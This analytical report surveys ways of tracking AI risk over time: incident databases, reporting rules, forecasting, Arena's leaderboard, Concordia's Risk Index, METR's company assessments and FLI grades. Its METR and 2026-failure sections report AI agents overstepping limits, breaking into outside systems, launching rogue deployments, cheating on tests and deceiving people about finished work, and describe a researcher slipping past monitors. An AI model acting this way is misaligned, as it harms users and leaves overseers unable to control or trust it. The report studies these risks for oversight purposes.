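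2. Rare occurrence: occasional incidents, at a low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents growing faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: a steady, high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but less often and less severely.
6. Rare and mitigated: few incidents, mostly minor, with working controls.

The idea of tying measures to broad phases comes from the pandemic, when governments had to act on poor data. An AI regulator might only monitor incidents in phase 2 but order audits in phase 4.

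Self-driving cars made a good test case because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles each year. These reports give a nearly complete count of collisions and a measure of exposure, a combination that is rare for AI. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the database, sorted each month into a phase, and did the same with the state's collision reports.

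The two sets of phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Reporting delays don't explain this. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delays raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which wasn't statistically significant.

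The test is somewhat unfair to the database. It had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases couldn't match in those 46. But they matched in only 13 of the other 39 months. The database series also included Teslas with human drivers supervising and a few incidents outside California, so some of the mismatch comes from different case definitions. The mismatch is still a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use the database without a better source to check it against.

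Adjusting for exposure also changed the apparent trend. Raw incident counts were about flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incident counts reflected growth in driving rather than worsening safety. A decline is plausible, but the one they found wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

They then read the underlying reports and used what they knew about the industry to pick out three events: the first incident involving Waymo, in February 2016; the arrival of its competitor Cruise, which they dated from an incident in June 2022; and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. By their account, this recovered two of the most important shifts in California's collision record. With only the database, the statistical method had missed three of the five shifts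 in that record.

This is promising but fairly weak evidence for expert judgment. The people who read the reports already knew the industry's history and had the state's data, so the test wasn't blind. They also concede that they identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. A stronger test would give the database reports to experts who hadn't seen the official record and ask them to write down the dates before seeing it.

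### Deepfakes, with no official record

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people, have no compulsory record to check against, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given eight popular deepfake tools, and used Google searches to adjust for media attention.

Their 296 incidents ran from March 2017 to September 2025. The adjusted figures jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw counts didn't surge until 2023. The jump remained when they varied their assumptions, such as how quickly to discount old GitHub stars. But every version of the adjustment relied on stars, and a star shows that a programmer liked a tool, not that anybody used it for fraud. If a few criminals began making thousands of deepfakes each, this measure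 of exposure would hardly change.

The name of the phase also depended on judgment. The full set of rules put deepfakes in "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention produced a lasting reduction. Their label may be the better description, but a regulator would respond differently to the two, so a bulletin that used these labels would have to publish the rules and any decision to overrule them.

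Even a correct label may not lead to action. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but no company could withdraw deepfake tools, which had thousands of copies online.

### Should companies have to report?

California's collision data exist because state law requires them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues for similar adverse-event reporting across AI, with developers and users telling the government about harm after it happens. The United States has required drug companies to report adverse reactions since 1962. It had already begun requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be marketed, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in the 1930s.

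The main argument for adverse-event reporting is that developers know things that regulators don't. Tests before release can't cover every way people will use a general-purpose model, and a company that writes its own risk assessment can choose what to emphasise. Adverse-event reporting leaves the company less discretion because a defined event triggers the report. Voluntary reporting systems tend to miss many events.

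Gailmard and colleagues accept several good objections to a reporting law. A company may fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit. A user may not realise that an AI system caused the problem. If the law covers too much, regulators may receive so many trivial reports that they overlook the serious ones.

Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow legal duty on the main developers to report severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Reports of everything else would be voluntary. Honest reporters would get some legal protection, much as NASA's aviation reporting system keeps reporters anonymous and shields them from some penalties. Generous protection could give a company less reason to prevent the next incident, so it would not cover deliberate misconduct.

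Abraham and colleagues want a broader duty that would extend the European Union's existing rules on serious incidents to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the worst to 15 days for the mildest. How broad the duty should be depends on what the reports are for. An engineer looking for new kinds of failure benefits from reports of near misses and odd minor faults. A bulletin that tracks a rate over time works better with a few severe events that everyone recognises, because companies will disagree less about whether to report them. But a narrow definition leaves out harms such as discrimination, which may be common without producing any single dramatic event.

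Neither version would produce a rate by itself. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports mean little without figures on how much people use each model. The obvious remedy is to require companies to report usage along with incidents, as California does for self-driving cars. Chatbots have no exact equivalent of miles driven, but tasks completed or hours of agent activity would be a decent start.

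### Recording ordinary use

Another way to get a denominator is to record ordinary uses of AI along with the failures. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes this for professions such as medicine and finance. Software would reduce each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its reasons, how much harm a mistake could do, whether the conclusion follows policy, whether evidence supports the reasons, whether the professional overruled the AI, and what the professional chose instead.

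Suppose a bank's AI system recommends rejecting a mortgage because the applicant has a short employment history. The recommendation may follow the bank's policy but rest on poor evidence, if short employment history only weakly predicts default. One case proves little, but thousands of cases in the same format might show that the system makes this mistake in a quarter of its rejections. The bank would know the total number of rejections because it had recorded them all.

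Tempest-Walters compares this to cholesterol research, which could not reliably link cholesterol to heart disease until laboratories measured it in the same way. The weak point is that a language model would do the scoring, and it might share the blind spots of the AI system it judges. In a small trial, the judge gave the same scores when it ran twice, but repeatable scores could still be consistently wrong. Nobody has yet used the method to find a pattern across many users, or shown that low scores predict actual harm.

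### What the forecast hubs got wrong

Good counts make forecasts possible, but don't guarantee good forecasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of American teams sent weekly forecasts to a shared hub, which combined them into an "ensemble" forecast, and the CDC published the results. The CDC has run a similar contest for flu, FluSight, almost every year since 2013.

The hubs compare each forecast with a simple one that assumes next week's figure will match this week's. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases. At state level, only seven of 22 models beat the simple forecast. The ensemble was among them, and it was one of only two that did at least as well as the simple forecast in every state and territory.

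The forecasters also gave ranges that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time. When cases were rising quickly in the winter of 2020, and again in the Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time. Those were the weeks when hospitals most needed accurate forecasts. The last set of case forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, was the worst, and the agency then stopped publishing them.

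Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) explain that the hub's organisers had already cut back in September 2021, withdrawing case forecasts for more than a week ahead and hospital forecasts for more than two weeks ahead. Their informal rule was not to publish forecasts whose 95% ranges had contained less than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. They kept producing the withdrawn forecasts for research, to see whether the forecasts improved.

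This was a sensible decision, although they chose the rule after looking at the results. An AI bulletin would do better to publish its rule for withdrawing forecasts before the first issue. Otherwise, readers may suspect the publisher of dropping forecasts that had become embarrassing. Reich and colleagues also warn that the longer forecasts could look accurate for months and then fail for weeks. A good record from a quiet period is therefore poor evidence of how forecasts will perform when conditions change, and publishers of AI bulletins might at first have only quiet periods to learn from.

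Flu forecasters seem to have improved modestly, since more of their models now beat the simple forecast, though the seasons differed. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that six of 23 models beat it in 2021–22. In CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 12 of 39 models beat it in every jurisdiction, and the ensemble ranked seventh overall. The ensemble still missed the steep rise in hospital admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January.

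Forecasters can avoid such misses by giving wider ranges. On 30 November 2026, CDC forecast between 10,900 and 41,400 flu admissions for the week ending 12 December. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so a hospital can't use it to plan staffing precisely, but it can learn from the forecast that admissions will probably rise.

Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths did much better than forecasts of cases. They beat the simple forecast by 33% one week ahead and by 47% four weeks ahead. This is probably because deaths come after cases, so forecasters could already see many of the infections that would lead to deaths. Similarly, AI forecasters would probably have more success predicting how many of this quarter's reported incidents will lead to an official investigation than when a new kind of failure will start to spread.

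## What do public leaderboards and risk indexes measure?

Leaderboards and risk indexes compare the models themselves, so they can show risk earlier than incident counts, which only grow after something has gone wrong. Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, mostly measures usefulness. The closest thing so far to a regular risk bulletin is Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which ranks models by how dangerous they are.

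### How votes become a rating

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and was later known as LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry system, which is similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. It looks for the set of strengths that best explains all the votes, using this rule:

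Chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If model A has a strength of 3, B has 1 and C has 0.5, A should beat B 75% of the time and B should beat C 67% of the time. The rule also predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

Arena then converts the strengths to a scale that looks like chess ratings, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls "purely cosmetic". If the scores work like chess ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

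The prediction about A and C is only safe if the questions stay similar. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with chess and tennis. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at both games, Tom would probably beat Ronald at chess, but we can't predict who would win at tennis. On Arena, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so models retired early were scored on a different mix of questions from later ones.

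Arena also has to correct for voters' habits. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from one new source favoured the model on the left of the screen and models from the company that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Even with perfect corrections, the votes would measure what people like, which is a sensible way to compare chatbots but has little to do with how dangerous they are. Some voters may well prefer a model that answers a dangerous question to one that refuses.

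For agents, Arena has replaced votes with records of what happens when people use the agents for their own work. It assigns models to sessions at random so that the better models don't get all the harder jobs. It checks, for example, whether users marked the task as a success and whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. Until 30 September 2026, though, the "steerability" score only measured how well an agent fixed mistakes after a user pointed them out, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit.

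In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which is much closer to a measure of risk. It covers unauthorised actions, claims attributed to the wrong source, and agents that say they have finished work when they haven't. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

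Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year by June. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The paid service sells detailed analyses to AI developers, the same kind of company that Arena ranks, and to other companies. This doesn't show that anyone has bought a better position, but it makes the rules for entering models important.

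### Testing 27 versions before a release

Singh and colleagues examined those rules using records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this stake in the result.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers entered several unnamed versions of a model, saw the scores privately, and published only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. They found no academic lab doing the same.

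Publishing only the best of many scores overstates a model's performance, even if all the versions tested are identical, because scores vary by chance. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors that size, the higher-scoring of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points too high. Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, so Meta could also pick one that voters actually preferred. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart.

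The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less helpful. The paper says in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the size of the gain depends on how much variation the simulation assumes.

Picking a better version is harmless if customers then get that version, but with Llama 4 they didn't. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena responded by adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard and publishing more than 2,000 of the disputed comparisons.

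Developers also get data from Arena, because they see the questions that users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. To test whether this data could help, they trained a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

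LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the real leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment is still decent evidence that a model can get much better at Arena's kind of question without getting better in general.

### What Arena changed

LMArena estimates that private testing adds about 11 points to a model's score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. On the chess rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of the time instead of 50%, which hardly any user would notice. But four other models fell between two scores only 17 points apart, so a few points can noticeably change a model's rank.

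Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. LMArena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's total is 38.6%, made up of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which people can download but whose developers disclose less about how they made them.

LMArena also denied that private testing was a secret policy, noting that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. In the same reply, it promised that future rules would explicitly let every developer test several versions. If the old rules didn't say this explicitly, smaller developers may not have known it was allowed.

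Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public will get the same one. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters, while the official list had 47.

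Arena has not adopted their first recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Developers can still test several unnamed versions and get the results privately. This would be a bigger problem for a risk bulletin than for a chatbot ranking, because a developer could keep testing until a version behaved well in the test, and readers would never hear about the others.

### Concordia's Risk Index

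Concordia runs its own tests instead of asking for votes. For each kind of risk, it uses some benchmarks to measure what a model can do and others to measure how safely it behaves.

In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the best score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, was 40, up from 25 a year earlier. The top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities had risen from 55.4 to 91.7. Four models beat human experts at finding faults in biological lab protocols. Safeguards were often weak. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%. The safety tests also covered honesty and 31 ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards.

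The Risk Index combines a capability score with a safety score, and the way it combines them can matter as much as the scores. One simple method would be:

Risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

Another would be to average capability and (100 − safety). The table applies both formulas to two invented models. The formulas are simplified illustrations, not Concordia's own.

| | Strong, careful model | Weak, careless model |
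|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 80 | 40 |
| Safety score | 90 | 60 |
| Risk by multiplying | 80 × 10 ÷ 100 = 8 | 40 × 40 ÷ 100 = 16 |
| Risk by averaging | (80 + 10) ÷ 2 = 45 | (40 + 40) ÷ 2 = 40 |

Multiplying makes the weak model look twice as risky as the strong one, while averaging makes the strong one look slightly riskier. Multiplying makes sense if a criminal has to get past the model's refusals, since a model that always refuses is no use to the criminal. It makes less sense if the criminal can download the model and train the refusals away, because capability should then count for more.

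Concordia reported that the highest Risk Index of any model so far had risen over the past year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Because this figure tracks the highest score so far, it can never fall, even if most new models are safer. Results for individual developers were more mixed. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then less risky in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while the scores of xAI's Grok models rose sharply in loss of control.

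A 50% higher index also doesn't mean that the harm is 50% more likely. With the multiplying formula, if the strong model's safety score fell from 90 to 85, its risk index would rise from 8 to 12. That five-point drop in one score raises the index by 50%, but it may or may not lead to more harm.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has carried two later updates. The report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and announced on 12 August that risk indexes had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

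That is a much bigger jump than the 17% to 50% in the first report. It came just after a new version, so more dangerous models, a different method, or both could have caused it. Scoring the older models with version 2.0 would show whether the new method raises their scores too. The threshold also needs a stated consequence, such as an inspection of the developer, or readers won't know what to do when a model crosses it.

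Concordia has working ties with at least one developer. Its staff wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with staff of Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Concordia should mention this collaboration whenever it rates Z.AI's models, though the collaboration isn't evidence of biased scores and could easily make the framework more practical.

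### Did the index miss the 2026 failures?

In its first report, Concordia rated OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as low-risk in every category, including loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on its risk index, "making it the current safest frontier model".

In 2026, agents from both companies took part in containment failures, acting on outside systems that their tests should not have affected. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At first sight, the index seems to have failed badly here.

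However, the agents in these failures ran on later models than the ones Concordia had rated, so the 2025 scores may have been accurate for the 2025 models. The conditions also differed. Many of the safety benchmarks measure how a model answers people, for example whether it refuses a harmful request. A model could refuse to explain a cyberattack to a stranger and still carry one out when it has tools, plenty of time and a task it can't otherwise finish.

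Some evidence suggests that good behaviour in one setting carries over to another. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios and found that a single general factor explained much of the variation across 37 kinds of behaviour, from honesty to scheming. If this is right, one overall safety score may be more informative than it sounds. But all 904 scenarios were tests, so the result doesn't show that the score would predict what agents do in real use.

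The failures don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have the worst models either. "Low-risk" meant low compared with the other developers on the platform, and those developers' agents might have done worse in the same position. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. But incident counts without a denominator can't be used to rank the companies.

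So the failures are weak evidence that Concordia ranked the developers in the wrong order, but good evidence that a low index doesn't guarantee that little will go wrong. The May 2026 report deserves some credit for singling out loss of control as the area without progress, about two months before the Hugging Face break-in. However, "stagnated" isn't a forecast, and it would have been equally consistent with a summer without such an incident.

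A proper test would compare each model's index at release with its failures per million agent tasks over the next six months. If models with a higher index failed more often, the index would have resolution, even if nobody could yet read it as a probability.

### What a ranking can tell a buyer

Rankings help buyers choose between products. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first of 69 models with 1,487 points, at a median cost of $33.11 and about an hour per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,291 points, but cost $2.17 and took 17 minutes. A company with a few very difficult jobs might pay for Claude, while one with thousands of routine jobs would probably choose Gemini.

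The company can't learn from the same ranking whether either model is safe enough to use, partly because the scores are relative. In the Bradley-Terry formula, predicted results depend only on the ratios between models' strengths, so multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change the predictions. If a safety ranking worked this way and every model became ten times safer, no score would change. Arena's agent scores have much the same limitation, because they compare each model with the average of the others.

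A hospital could therefore have an unacceptable number of medication errors with the top-ranked agent, or almost none with the bottom-ranked one. Concordia's index isn't purely relative, since a model's score can rise even if its rank doesn't, but a score of 12 doesn't correspond to any number of errors.

A publisher could fill this gap by matching scores to outcomes. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents with an index below 10 made one serious error in every 10,000 tasks and agents above 20 made five in every 10,000. A hospital that gives its agent 20,000 tasks a year could then expect about two serious errors a year from an agent in the first group, or ten from one in the second, before any checks by staff. It could compare the cost of those errors with the cost of a pharmacist.

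Arena is well placed to start on this because it counts sessions as well as failures. The Coding Index alone draws on more than a million sessions. If Arena published the number of unauthorised actions per thousand sessions next to each model's rank, buyers could see how often those actions occur, though the hospital would still have to ask how closely Arena's users resemble its own staff.

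## What have repeated expert assessments of AI companies found?

A leaderboard can rank only the models its publisher can run. AI companies use their newest models internally before release, and outsiders normally learn little about this use. METR has tried to learn more by examining several companies from the inside. Other experts grade the companies' safety practices, test their models for a government, or summarise the research for many governments.

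### Why assess a company instead of a model?

A risk assessment at a model's release comes late if the company's staff have already been using the model for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. An agent inside the company may also have access to code and computers that no customer's agent could reach.

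Much of the risk also depends on the company. Two companies could run the same model, but one might read its agents' logs every day while the other never reads them. METR therefore planned to evaluate each company separately and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

Model release dates also make a poor schedule for risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine METR model evaluation reports in 2025, but none between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026. Companies kept using AI during those seven months, and METR's first assessment of several companies at once fell in the middle of that period.

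### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent told to test code might start extra copies of itself on spare company computers and leave them running.

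Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

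METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It used "motive" to mean only whether agents might attempt something harmful, so it didn't have to settle whether an AI system can want anything.

METR found that the agents had considerable means. They did significant engineering work at the companies and could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they completed some tasks that would take people weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were much weaker when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to predict an opponent's actions. An agent would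 need these skills to keep a rogue deployment hidden.

To assess motive, METR gathered incidents from the companies' published documents and private reports, and from its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent might start a small rogue deployment just to get more computing power for its task.

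METR put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave, the kind of evidence used for the safety half of Concordia's Risk Index. It preferred cases in which agents had misbehaved while trying to complete a task.

Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and a capable attacker could disable or fool some of them. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so they would have left such notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher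 did.

METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The upper limit is probably the most useful finding, since a regulator can plan around the claim that a company could still shut its agents down. But that claim depends on agents being poor at stealth and needing to reason in readable text, and either could change with the next model. It also depends partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which METR took on trust.

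The report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed. By then, the period in which METR expected the danger to grow had already been under way for two months.

### Silent exits and missing details

METR had more editorial freedom than in its earlier work for companies, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. The four companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But METR warned that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

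Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its unpublished information. So readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, perhaps after seeing a bad private report. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the ones that stay will make the industry look safer than it is. METR could easily fix this next time by announcing the participants at the start.

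Companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. Some interesting details were removed from the report without notice to the reader.

Finally, METR needed to stay on good terms with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, as most careful writers would. But METR says the relationships influenced its judgement calls, including which redactions to contest. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report would be little help to a regulator choosing which of the four to inspect.

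METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and it stands by its conclusions. The terms probably weaken the details more than the overall finding, because a company couldn't redact METR's own judgement of the risk. They would be a bigger problem in a series, because if a company left between two editions, readers might mistake the change in membership for a change in risk.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. Its list of company assessments on 20 November included a second exercise, from August to October, but this appears to cover only Anthropic and to study how much AI is speeding up research there. METR's home page featured no second four-company report on 5 December. The Frontier Risk Report is therefore a single observation so far, and it can't show whether the risk of a rogue deployment has risen since March.

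The questions in the next edition may at least be more consistent. METR now recommends that companies provide evidence on three subjects: their agents' misbehaviour, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. The evidence on misbehaviour would include a check on whether training has merely suppressed signs of a worse problem.

### Checking Anthropic's own risk reports

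Experts can also assess a company repeatedly by reviewing what it publishes about itself. METR has done this with Anthropic's risk reports, including the section on automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, and their abilities would then grow faster than people could make them safe.

Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as "very low". In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

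If METR had used only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of other evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A bulletin should publish its evidence along with its rating, because a reader who saw only "very low" from both organisations would have assumed that METR found Anthropic's argument convincing.

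Anthropic's next report, in August, covered models as of 15 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These two judgements are compatible, because an early-warning threshold should come well before the point of serious danger. But this warning took 16 weeks to reach the public, from 15 July to METR's review on 5 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

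Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra was writing in November about a newer METR study, so this doesn't contradict METR's more cautious judgement about July. That study found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

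METR agreed with a risk rating of "very low" in May and "low" in November. The risk may well have risen, but the two reviews are hard to read as a trend because neither rating has a number attached, the models were different, and Anthropic updated its threshold for automated R&D between the two reports. Anthropic could show how much the threshold change mattered by stating whether the July models would have crossed the old threshold too.

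The terms of METR's reviews also vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly lightweight METR review based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. For the R&D review two weeks later, METR also had extensive unpublished data. METR could therefore examine the R&D section much more closely, which matters to readers comparing the two sections.

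### Grades for companies

The best-known report card for AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. FLI organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For the index, FLI's staff collect evidence from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grades each company in six areas, among them risk assessment, current harms and governance.

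The overall grades in the first three editions were:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− |

Five of the six original companies got a better grade in the third edition than in the first. Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies published more about their safety work during 2025. But FLI also changed the number of indicators from 42 to 33 to 35, and the size of the panel from seven experts to six to eight. Z.ai's fall from D to F and back within a year could reflect what the company did, or FLI's choice of questions and graders. Having each new panel also grade a sample of the previous edition's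 evidence would help separate these explanations.

Letter grades can also hide or exaggerate small movements. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.67 and its grade stayed at C+. OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31, which moved it from C to C+. The two companies then had the same grade, but OpenAI's score was closer to that of Google DeepMind, which had 2.08 and a C, than to Anthropic's.

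A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected in July 2025 that the index didn't take all of the company's safety work into account. Relying on public evidence does have this limitation, but companies can fix much of it by publishing more or answering the survey in full. FLI itself raised a problem that is harder to fix. Companies score higher for voluntary disclosure and self-governance, which are less common among Chinese companies, partly because the Chinese government already regulates AI. An F for DeepSeek may therefore be weaker evidence about how dangerous its models are than an F for an American company would be.

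Grades for safety practices don't measure risk. Anthropic came first in all three editions, but it builds some of the most capable models in the world, and METR thinks some of them may have crossed an early-warning threshold. The panel seems to have recognised this when it graded "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. No company scored above a D in that category in either 2025 edition.

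### A government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models, some of them before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. It describes broad trends and doesn't grade companies.

AISI found that AI models were rapidly getting better at hacking. In early 2024, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about 10% of the time, and by 2025 they averaged about 50%. AISI also estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in two years.

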